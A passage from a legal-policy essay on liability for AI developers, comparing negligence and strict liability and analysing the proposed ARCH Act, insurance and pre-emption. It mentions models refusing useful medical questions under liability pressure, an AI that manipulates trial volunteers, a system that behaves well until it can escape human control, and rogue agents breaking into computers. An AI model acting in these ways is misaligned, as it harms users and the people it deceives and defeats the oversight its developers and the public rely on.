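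Negligence has the advantage of making potential victims more careful. Under strict liability, drivers would pay for every accident, so pedestrians would have less financial reason to wear reflective clothing. Shavell thinks this matters little when victims risk injury, because they already want to avoid being hurt, but he concedes that it matters more when only property is at stake. Most of the harm in 2026 was to computer systems, whose owners can do a lot to protect them. Still, companies already have to defend themselves against human hackers, and a court can reduce the damages awarded to a company that left an obvious security hole open.

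There is some evidence that liability affects behaviour. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied the 50 American states and Washington, D.C., from 1970 to 1998. Some states adopted no-fault laws in this period, which limit drivers' liability for injuries they cause. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that these laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%. The estimate doesn't show whether people drove more or drove worse, and it measures the effect of reducing liability, not of replacing negligence with strict liability.

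Anna Alberini and David Austin came closer to that comparison in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (1999). They compared states that made polluters pay for cleaning up hazardous waste regardless of fault with states that did not. The apparent effect on spills varied by chemical. The theory is therefore clearer than the evidence, even in industries with thousands of accidents to study.

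### Benefits that developers are not paid for

Ramakrishnan's main objection starts from the benefits AI brings to people who never pay for it. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine. A clear answer may save a life, but the developer earns only a small part of a subscription fee. The same answer may help another person take an overdose. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for every such overdose but earn almost nothing from the lives saved, so it would have a reason to make its model refuse too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

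Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to a chatbot that suggests a plausible but mistaken diagnosis to a doctor, and to a model that writes code most users need for innocent purposes. Strict liability might also lead a developer to sell to businesses instead of the public, even if the public would benefit more, because some members of the public who use chatbots are mentally ill.

An English judge gave the traditional argument for strict liability in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a steam-powered traction engine burned a haystack. He said that if the owner cannot earn enough from the machine to pay for the damage, the public is better off without it. That reasoning holds when the owner's earnings reflect what the machine is worth to everyone. Ramakrishnan doubts that AI developers' earnings do, and cites vaccines as a comparison. Lawsuits probably drove some useful vaccines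 off the American market, and after Congress shielded the makers, companies developed new ones.

Courts may already take public benefits into account. According to *The Domain of Torts*, when an activity's benefits go to the public, judges weigh them against its expected harm and do not impose liability if the benefits are greater and precautions cost too much.

Shavell's reply is to pay firms for the benefits separately. Suppose a blasting job causes $5,000 of expected harm to neighbours and brings $1,000 of benefit to other people in the town. The firm should face a cost of $4,000. Under strict liability it pays $5,000, which is too much, while under negligence a careful firm pays nothing, which is too little. Strict liability plus a $1,000 subsidy brings the firm's cost to $4,000. Without a subsidy, strict liability comes closer in this case, but negligence would come closer if the outside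 benefit were more than $2,500, half the harm. Weil also favours subsidies, such as grants, tax credits and prizes.

Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the decisions he worries about. A developer that received $1 billion a year for doing useful work would still lose money each time its model answered a question that led to a lawsuit, so it would accept the subsidy and have the model refuse such questions. To change that incentive, the government would have to subsidise particular capabilities in particular circumstances, which would take great expertise, and Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon. Reimbursing developers after each lawsuit would be easier, but the government would then in effect be compensating the victims, and there would be little point in making victims sue first.

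This is a good answer for products like medical chatbots. It is much less persuasive for testing dangerous capabilities and using unreleased models inside the company, which have the best claim to strict liability, because neither involves refusing a patient's question. The main public benefit of a hacking test is learning how dangerous the model is, and a government could pay for that directly by funding tests whose results the developer shares. Weil himself says liability will not produce enough safety research, because rivals can use the results for free, and he suggests prizes for breakthroughs.

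Evidence on innovation supports both sides. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American manufacturers with different liability costs. Firms with low or moderate costs spent more on developing products as those costs rose, and the increase was 15% at the average liability cost. Firms with very high costs spent less as their costs rose.

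*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, examines lawsuits over failed jaw implants. After the implant's manufacturer went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw Teflon. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but it and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patenting of new implants then fell by about a third relative to other medical devices. A model developer whose customers build hospital software is in a similar position to DuPont. The study also counts against a claim in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, which says its writers had never heard of a company abandoning something for fear of strict liability. The lawsuits against DuPont were not purely about strict liability, but fear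 of litigation did drive companies out of a business.

Strict liability can even discourage safety features, depending on what triggers liability. American product law treats a malfunction as a defect even if the maker was careful. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, notes that a filter meant to block harmful content "malfunctions" every time something gets through. A developer could therefore be liable for adding a filter that was very good but imperfect, which Geistfeld calls a "perfection tax". The rule for blasting avoids this problem because the blaster pays for the damage with or without a safety barrier.

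### Do developers want to know?

Liability can discourage a company from investigating its own product, because it may find evidence that a victim's lawyer can use. Ramakrishnan considers this the most troubling effect of liability on AI, because the developers are the only people who can learn much about the risks. Test results can show that the model caused the harm. They can also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish very bad conduct. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had the same reasons not to investigate their products.

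Under negligence, a record of thorough testing helps the developer prove that it was careful, but the same record may reveal a warning that it ignored. Under strict liability, careful testing is no defense, so the record can only help the victim show causation or justify a larger award.

If a criminal uses a model through the developer's servers, the developer has logs of what happened. If the criminal downloaded open weights, the victim may never prove which model was involved. Any rule that requires proof of causation therefore gives developers an incentive to release open weights, the riskier choice. Under negligence, a jury may partly offset this incentive by holding that choice against the developer, but strict liability provides no such offset.

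*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses examples from nuclear energy, aviation, health care and cybersecurity to make the opposite case, that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. That is plausible under negligence, where good records can win a case. It is harder to see how documentation would do this under strict liability, except by helping the developer avoid accidents.

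Lawsuits also bring out information that companies would not publish. To prove negligence, a victim has to find out what the company did wrong, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that damage to a company's reputation can deter it more than the compensation it pays. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week. Under strict liability, victims would have less need to look for such evidence, though their lawyers would still look for it to claim punitive damages.

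Ramakrishnan concludes that neither rule solves the problem. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages when a developer causes harm that it failed to discover and disclose, or when it did not employ independent investigators. In rare catastrophes, directors might have to pay personally. These measures would rightly penalize ignorance, though he doubts that they would fully counteract the incentive to avoid investigating.

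### When the damage exceeds what the firm can pay

Consider a developer that can pay at most $50 billion. It plans a release with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $500 million. A precaution would halve the risk.

| | Society | The firm under strict liability | The firm under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $500 million | $50 million | $50 million |
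| Expected loss with the precaution | $250 million | $25 million | Nothing |
| What the precaution saves | $250 million | $25 million | $50 million |
| Is it worth buying for $40 million? | Yes | No | Yes |

The firm counts a catastrophe as a $50 billion loss because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. Under strict liability, the precaution halves the chance of that loss, which saves the firm $25 million in expected liability, less than the precaution's $40 million cost. Under negligence, a firm that has taken reasonable care owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens, so the precaution removes the whole $50 million of expected liability and the firm buys it.

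Economists have known about this problem for decades, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is one of the standard papers on it. Ramakrishnan applies it to AI and adds a point about office politics. Under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that good safety practice may save the company from ruin, but they can't make that argument under strict liability.

But negligence's advantage depends on what victims can prove. If they could show only 40% of the time that the firm had skipped the precaution, skipping it would cost the firm $20 million in expected damages, not $50 million, and negligence would give it less reason for care than strict liability does. Negligence gives the stronger incentive only if victims would succeed more than half the time, and the firm buys the $40 million precaution only if they would succeed more than 80% of the time. Those odds seem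 achievable for a simple measure such as cutting off internet access, but not for the quality of a training process that outsiders barely understand.

The proposals to help victims prove negligence therefore matter a good deal. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness when a model behaves like a criminal. The Effective Altruism Forum post would go further and require the developer to prove that it was careful, as airlines must in some accident claims. Either change would improve victims' chances of winning, and so strengthen developers' incentive to take care, without making careful firms pay.

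A demanding standard can also fail if it costs too much to meet. Ramakrishnan imagines a firm worth $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of harm. A $10 million safety programme would leave a 1% chance of disaster, a $50 million programme 0.5%, and a $200 million programme 0.1%. Under strict liability, the $10 million programme is best for the firm, because it adds only $50 million of expected liability. If courts accept the $50 million programme as reasonable care, negligence does better, since the firm can buy that programme and owe nothing. But if courts insist on the $200 million programme, the firm will find it cheaper to buy the $10 million one and risk bankruptcy. The $200 million programme is by far the best for society, but the firm wouldn't choose it under either rule.

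Negligence also does nothing to discourage a careful firm from making a release. If the first firm takes the precaution, $250 million of expected harm remains. Suppose the release would earn the firm $10 million after all other costs. Under strict liability, it would face $25 million of expected liability and cancel. Under negligence, it would expect no liability because it had taken care, and it would go ahead. The same firm could therefore take more care under negligence than under strict liability and still expose the public to more danger by making more releases.

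When the firm can pay in full, these distortions disappear and strict liability gives it the same incentive to take care that society has. The choice between strict liability and negligence therefore depends on which accidents the law is trying to prevent. A large developer can easily pay for the damage from break-ins like those of 2026, but no developer could pay for a pandemic started with a model's help.

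Firms can also avoid liability by putting dangerous work in companies with too few assets to pay damages. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), compared American industries that exposed workers to long-term hazards with safer ones. They estimated that efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. An AI developer could hand its most dangerous tests to a small subsidiary or contractor. Courts would need to hold the company that ordered the test responsible, as the Privy Council did with the fuel company in *Rubis*.

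A firm that has already caused a ruinous accident may become even more dangerous. Ramakrishnan notes that while it waits for judgment, its best hope may be to gamble on something that would earn enough to pay the damages. For an AI developer, that could mean rushing to build a more powerful model.

### Charging developers for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or stop the courts from working. He would make developers pay for that risk when their systems cause smaller harms. In his example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer severe side effects. They could sue for their injuries, and Weil would add punitive damages for the larger disaster that such a deceptive system might have caused.

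The amount courts would need to charge for each near miss depends on how many occur for each catastrophe. In the example, the firm has $50 billion and could cause a $500 billion catastrophe. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could charge $500 million for each one. The release would produce one near miss on average, so the firm would expect to pay $500 million, the full expected harm. If there are only ten near misses per catastrophe, the charge for each would have to be $50 billion, which is everything the firm has. The method fails if the required charge is any larger. Weil acknowledges this and suggests that government approval before release may be necessary if near misses turn out to be rare.

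The incidents of 2026 suggest that small accidents are common, which helps Weil's case. But they may not be small versions of the catastrophe people fear. Weil himself describes a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control, and such a system would produce no warnings. A developer might also learn to prevent embarrassing minor incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely.

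Victims would also have to sue, and Hugging Face chose not to. Developers found many of the 2026 cases by searching their own records, sometimes months later. A company that faced a $500 million penalty for each near miss would have a strong reason not to search. Weil's proposal would probably need something like Ramakrishnan's extra damages for concealment, set high enough that hiding a near miss cost more than reporting it.

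American law is another obstacle. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, says it currently places strong limits on punitive damages. Courts generally reserve them for malice or reckless indifference, so a careful developer would owe none. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. A company that lost $5 million could therefore rarely win more than about $45 million in punitive damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case.

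Weil's best precedent is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court let a $10 million award stand although the victim had lost only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But that scheme was a deliberate fraud. Awarding damages for a small chance of a disaster affecting millions of strangers would go well beyond *TXO*, and expert estimates of that chance vary enormously.

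### Insurers as regulators

A law could instead require developers to carry insurance. If the firm with $50 billion had to buy $100 billion of cover, and insurers charged exactly the expected cost, the premium would be $100 million, or $50 million with the precaution. The precaution would save the firm at least $50 million, so the firm would spend $40 million on it even under strict liability.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and the policy gives the firm no extra reason to take care. For smaller accidents, insurance would make the firm less careful, because the insurer would pay for a $20 billion accident that the firm would otherwise have paid for itself. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard.

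Trout (2025) asks in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* when insurers reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can make customers bear part of each loss, charge riskier customers more, inspect them, refuse to cover dangerous practices and pay for safety research. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has an interest in the answer, though the company did not fund the research.

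In Trout's account, insurance can help only if something is already distorting a firm's decisions. Frontier AI developers face several such distortions: they may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, they are racing for market share, they underspend on safety research that rivals can copy, and their founders tend to be overconfident. Insurers have little to add for ordinary product failures, which customers already punish by leaving, but more for catastrophes that hurt strangers.

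Trout doesn't expect the market to produce this insurance without a law. He recommends requiring a few leading developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, rather than routine accidents, ideally through one specialised insurer that they jointly own. Developers could not meet the requirement by each setting up its own private insurer, because the developer's own money would still be at risk. Trout also thinks insurance works best alongside a rule that makes one party pay without proof of fault, so strict liability and compulsory insurance may work better together than either alone.

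The main difficulty is the size of the potential losses. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) warns that a single failure could do more damage than any insurer could absorb. A mutual insurer with only a few members would be especially weak, because they use similar methods and could suffer similar accidents. But insurance doesn't have to cover the whole loss to be useful. In the example, $100 billion of cover was enough to change the firm's decision, although it would have left most victims of a $500 billion catastrophe uncompensated.

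The best evidence that insurers can prevent accidents comes from petrol stations. Michigan had a public fund that paid to clean up leaks from underground tanks and charged every owner much the same. When the state closed the fund, owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for old or leak-prone tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied 14 years of records on individual sites in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011). They found that leaks fell by more than 20% because owners replaced or closed their worst tanks before they leaked. This prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million.

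Car insurance had the opposite effect. Cohen and Dehejia found that compulsory insurance laws reduced the number of uninsured drivers, but that the extra insurance led to more traffic deaths. An insurer can't see how somebody drives the way it can look up the age of a tank.

An insurer of frontier AI would have no record of past catastrophes on which to base its prices, and the most important precautions happen inside the developer's systems. To assess them, the insurer would need the right to inspect training runs, read incident logs and attend tests. Developers have so far given outsiders this access only occasionally and on their own terms.

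## What would a statute classing AI development as abnormally dangerous change?

A legislature could class frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous in one sentence, while American judges could do so only after weighing the evidence in a lawsuit. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, drafted a bill for the states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. Section 5 declares the "development, training, and release of a frontier AI model" abnormally dangerous under the state's common law.

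In a state that passed the bill, a victim of a catastrophe would not have to argue that care cannot remove the danger or that the work is uncommon. Legislatures have long had the power to impose liability without fault. In *New York Central Railroad v. White* (1917), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law that made employers compensate injured workers even if nobody had been careless.

No state appears to have passed the ARCH Act. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, but these cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

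### Which harms would count

The bill makes developers strictly liable only for "catastrophic harm", which means harm that results in at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

None of the accidents of 2026 came close to the Act's threshold. Hugging Face would have gained nothing from the Act, and if an escaped agent killed 99 people, their families would gain nothing either.

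Under the Act, deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. If a company with hundreds of millions of users had chatbots that caused 100 deaths in a year through bad medical advice, every family would have a claim without proof of fault, even though nothing had happened that most people would call a catastrophe. The Act would then lead developers to make their models refuse useful medical questions, as Ramakrishnan worries. Each family would also need evidence about the other 99 deaths, and the developer could dispute the cause of every one.

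The infrastructure test has no minimum number of victims or dollars. It might also let people recover purely financial losses, which the Third Restatement excludes. If an agent blacked out a city, a shop that lost a day's sales could argue that it had suffered catastrophic harm. The bill does not list which losses victims can recover, so a court would have to decide.

The opening declaration may reach further than the Institute intended. According to the Institute's summary, frontier development counts as ultra-hazardous only when a model causes catastrophic harm, but the declaration has no such limit, and section 8 of the bill preserves every other common-law claim. If an AI agent wiped a company's servers, the company could sue at common law for a few million dollars, arguing that the legislature had already classed frontier development as abnormally dangerous. A judge might well reject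 this argument, because the bill's stated purposes mention only catastrophic harm. Adding "for the purposes of this Act" to the declaration would settle the point.

### Which developers would pay

A company is a "frontier AI developer" if it has conducted or directed a training run of more than 10^26 operations and also develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The definition also covers companies that control the developer or share its management, so a developer could not avoid it by moving dangerous work into a subsidiary. The threshold is in square brackets, which lets each state choose its own.

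In December 2026 Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less computing than the threshold (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic's figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run, according to a LessWrong forum post (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). At first sight, the threshold therefore misses much of the frontier.

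The bill's wording avoids most of this problem because the threshold applies to the company, not to each model. Once a company has done one training run above the threshold, all of its sufficiently capable models count, however little compute it used to train them. Anthropic said that "most" of this year's Claude models fall below the threshold, so it has presumably crossed it at least once. The Future of Life Institute's summary, however, describes the covered models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A law based on that summary would be much weaker, because it would leave out most of this year's Claude models.

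A company that stayed below the statute's computing threshold would escape it entirely, even if its model caused a pandemic. That gap will grow if developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss strong models, and that the company had recommended 10^25 since June (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently.

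Lowering the compute threshold would bring in many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations, compared with 45 to 148 for 10^26. The bill also requires that a frontier model be capable of causing a catastrophe. Deaths in an accident would prove that capability, but until then a developer with a borderline model could only guess whether the bill applied, which would make it hard to decide how much insurance to buy.

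Developers have suggested measuring something other than computing power, such as pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning. A law based on it would therefore not account for the kind of training that made OpenAI's research model so persistent in July.

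### Chains of developers, open weights and customers

Several frontier developers may have worked on one model, with one training the base model and another retraining it for hacking. The ARCH Act lets a victim recover full damages from either company, and the one that pays can then claim a share from the other. If the damage is $10 billion and the second company, responsible for 30% of it, is bankrupt, the first pays the full $10 billion, including $3 billion it can't recover from the second.

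The chain covers only a single model's history. If a criminal had consulted chatbots from three unrelated companies, the victims would still have to show which chatbot had contributed to the harm.

For open-weight releases, the bill drops the rule that protects sellers of dangerous things. A developer that publishes weights must pay for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe within five years of release, including one caused by a version someone else has altered. Mackenzie Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, had earlier recommended that the Senate consider similar liability for open weights and stolen models, or a duty to keep weights secure.

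This clause fits awkwardly with the Act's general rule, which has no five-year limit and does not require the harm to be foreseeable. A developer could argue that the clause replaces the general rule for models it has published. If a court agreed, developers would face less liability for publishing a model's weights than for keeping them on their own servers. That would encourage them to publish weights, which they cannot undo.

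| Event | Would the ARCH Act make the developer pay? |
|---|---|
| A customer's agent disables a regional power grid | Yes, and the customer is exempt under the Act |
| Terrorists use downloaded weights to kill 200 people four years after release | Yes, if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable |
| The same attack happens six years after release | Doubtful, because of the five-year limit |
| A thief uses stolen weights to kill 200 people | Probably, since the general rule has no exception for theft |
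| A university retrains a published model, which then kills 100 patients | Yes, if foreseeable, while the university is exempt under the Act |

The exemption covers distributors, cloud providers, end users, toolmakers, universities and businesses that use a model, as long as no frontier developer controls them. It applies only to claims under the Act, so the customer in the first example could still be liable for negligence, and being "end users" would not protect the terrorists from other claims.

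The bill would also override terms of service that force victims into arbitration or limit a developer's liability, and contracts that require customers to reimburse the developer for claims under the Act. The Institute included these provisions because developers use business contracts to shift the risk onto smaller firms, which can rarely test the models.

The second of these clauses seems to go too far. It voids any contract term that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" such a developer for liability under the Act. Liability insurers make that promise. A court would probably read the clause as aimed at customers, since insurance pays victims and nothing else in the bill appears to disfavor it. But an insurer facing billions of dollars in claims would have a strong reason to argue for the literal meaning, so a legislature should exempt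 insurance expressly.

### The nuclear precedent

Congress was more careful about insurance when it dealt with nuclear power. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers would cover no more than $60 million per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy the available insurance and promised up to $500 million more in public money. It capped the total liability of everyone involved in an accident at $560 million.

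At first the Act left victims to rely on state law, under which some might have had to prove negligence. In 1966 Congress made operators give up their main defences, including that they had been careful, for any accident the regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, the regulator ruled that the accident did not qualify because little radiation had reached the public. Insurers still paid about $71 million. The ARCH Act's thresholds create the same risk that liability without fault will exist in the statute but almost never apply.

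Starting in 1975, Congress replaced the public money with the industry's own. Each site now has $500 million of insurance, and if one accident exhausts it, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which raises the total to about $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others run their plants, and after Three Mile Island the industry set up its own body to inspect the plants.

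An AI pool would be much smaller than the nuclear fund because so few companies would contribute. If five developers joined on the same terms, they would have about $1.3 billion for an accident, barely more than the amount of property damage at which the ARCH Act begins to apply. To match the nuclear fund, each would have to pledge more than $3 billion.

The cap makes the scheme easier to insure, but it also subsidizes operators, who don't pay for damage above it. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), partly because Congress had promised to act if a disaster cost more. The ARCH Act has no cap, so victims could in theory recover all their losses. But the bill doesn't require developers to hold insurance or set money aside, so in practice victims could collect only what the developer owned.

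### Before and after an accident

After a catastrophe, the Act would remove the developer's best defence, which is that it took reasonable care. It would also bar the developer from arguing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. This could matter as much as the change in the standard of care, because developers often describe what their agents did in July as unexpected.

Victims would no longer need to find out what went wrong inside the company. They would still have to prove that a particular model caused the harm and that the harm passed a threshold. They could sue as a group, within six years of when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. The statute would protect users as well as third parties, whereas the Third Restatement would exclude most users.

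Insurers could predict some claims more easily because they would no longer have to guess how a jury might view a developer's precautions. The size of the possible losses would be just as uncertain. Some insurers might respond by excluding claims under the Act from ordinary policies, leaving developers to bear the risk themselves.

State officials would gain little power over developers. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, a small sum for a frontier developer, or unlimited penalties when the harm is to critical infrastructure. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, but section 5 of the Act doesn't forbid any conduct, so it is hard to see what a judge could order a developer to stop doing before anyone was hurt. The Act doesn't require developers to get a licence or report accidents, and it creates no inspector. A company could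 train, test and release any model, and would owe nothing until a catastrophe happened.

### Other ways to make developers pay

The ARCH Act covers very large harms, whether an agent or a criminal caused them. Several other proposals would help the victim of an ordinary rogue agent. A 2025 Rhode Island Senate bill, which did not become law, would have made developers of advanced models liable without proof of carelessness when a model injured someone who wasn't using it. The rule would have applied if a person who did the same thing would have committed a tort and the user had not intended it. That comes close to treating the model as the developer's employee.

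For smaller harms, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, so that victims could sue over a defect. In earlier advice to the Senate, the Future of Life Institute (2024) recommended that courts presume negligence for harm from advanced models below the strict-liability threshold. That presumption would have helped a victim in Hugging Face's position, who could show that agents had broken in but not that the developer had failed to take care.

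The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft published by two Democrats and one Republican in Congress, would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The July breach looks like a clear example of such an action. The draft would not impose anything like the ARCH Act's requirement of 100 deaths, but a victim of deliberate misuse might not be covered, since the model would have done what its user intended.

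Other members of Congress have proposed narrower changes:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want civil and criminal liability for developers and operators whose agents hack into computers (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).
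- The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products but would hold developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, as Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes.
- Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would do nearly the opposite of the ARCH Act, limiting developers' liability in return for transparency (VentureBeat).

The Trump administration has also favoured lawsuits over new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt existing law covers rogue agents. If the experts are right, relying on lawsuits without changing the law would leave many victims without compensation.

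### Approval before release

Liability leaves the developer to decide whether to release a dangerous model, whereas a licensing law gives that decision to the government. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

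The SAFE AI Act would combine both methods. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal deployment and release. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, so it could control steps that the ARCH Act does not regulate. Hashim and colleagues think the draft's main weakness is that most of it would not apply for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

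Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)). The ARCH Act's thresholds are similar, but a court applying them would count people who had already died, while a regulator under Anthropic's draft would have to predict how many might die, which is much harder. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. The criticism seems fair if the thresholds replaced the government's existing powers, since nobody can reliably estimate deaths from a model before people have used it.

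An official may approve a model without noticing a danger, or a company may change the model after approval. Liability covers both cases, provided that approval is not a defence. The ARCH Act's findings state that liability for dangerous activities does not depend on whether a company followed industry practice, and the bill contains no defence based on regulatory approval.

### Would it drive developers away?

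The usual objection from industry and its supporters is that strict liability would slow innovation. LawAI calls this the strongest argument against it, and replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. But this reply doesn't account for the benefits that developers don't get paid for. It is stronger for the ARCH Act than for most strict liability proposals, because the Act's thresholds would exclude most everyday mistakes, and a company that expects its model to kill 100 people should not release it. The rule that adds up separate deaths over a year weakens this defence, but legislators could drop that rule and keep the Act for single disasters.

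Developers might also threaten to leave the state, but they would have little reason to. The bill applies whenever a resident is harmed, so a company that stopped selling in Vermont would still be liable to Vermonters. It also applies if people in the state can use the model, even if the harm occurs elsewhere. Vermont could therefore set the rule for accidents across the country, and developers would argue that this exceeds its constitutional powers. The clause based on harm to residents would be much easier to defend.

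Foreign competition is a better objection. A Chinese company that publishes its weights may have no American assets, so victims could win a judgment and collect nothing. The Act would make American companies pay while their foreign rivals in effect did not. Strict liability would still be worthwhile for harm caused by American developers, but it would do little about dangerous models downloaded from overseas.

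### Could Congress override it?

Even if a state passed the ARCH Act, Congress could override it (pre-emption). In June 2026 two House members, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A statute declaring AI development abnormally dangerous would be an obvious target. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it harmful on balance because it would override state laws. In September Senate negotiators were working on a text that would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

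Opinion in Congress has since moved away from pre-emption. None of the three main bills in early December would displace stronger state laws. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). In a September letter published by ARI (2026), the Future of Life Institute and other groups had asked Senate leaders to preserve the states' power to go further. Congress has passed none of these bills, so a later compromise could still bring pre-emption back.

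The wording of any federal pre-emption clause would affect what states could do. Dean Ball's draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* would give the country a three-year "learning period" without a patchwork of state AI rules, but would keep the common law as a way to hold developers accountable. Under such a law, a state's judges could class hacking tests as abnormally dangerous, but its legislature could not pass the ARCH Act.

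If Congress licensed frontier AI without mentioning state liability, the closest precedent would again come from the nuclear industry. Karen Silkwood worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma, and in 1974 tests found plutonium on her body and in her flat. After her death, a jury ordered the plant's owner, Kerr-McGee, to pay $10 million in punitive damages. The company argued that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed, but held that Oklahoma's courts could still award the damages. It relied partly on the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress had written on the assumption that victims would keep their claims under state law.
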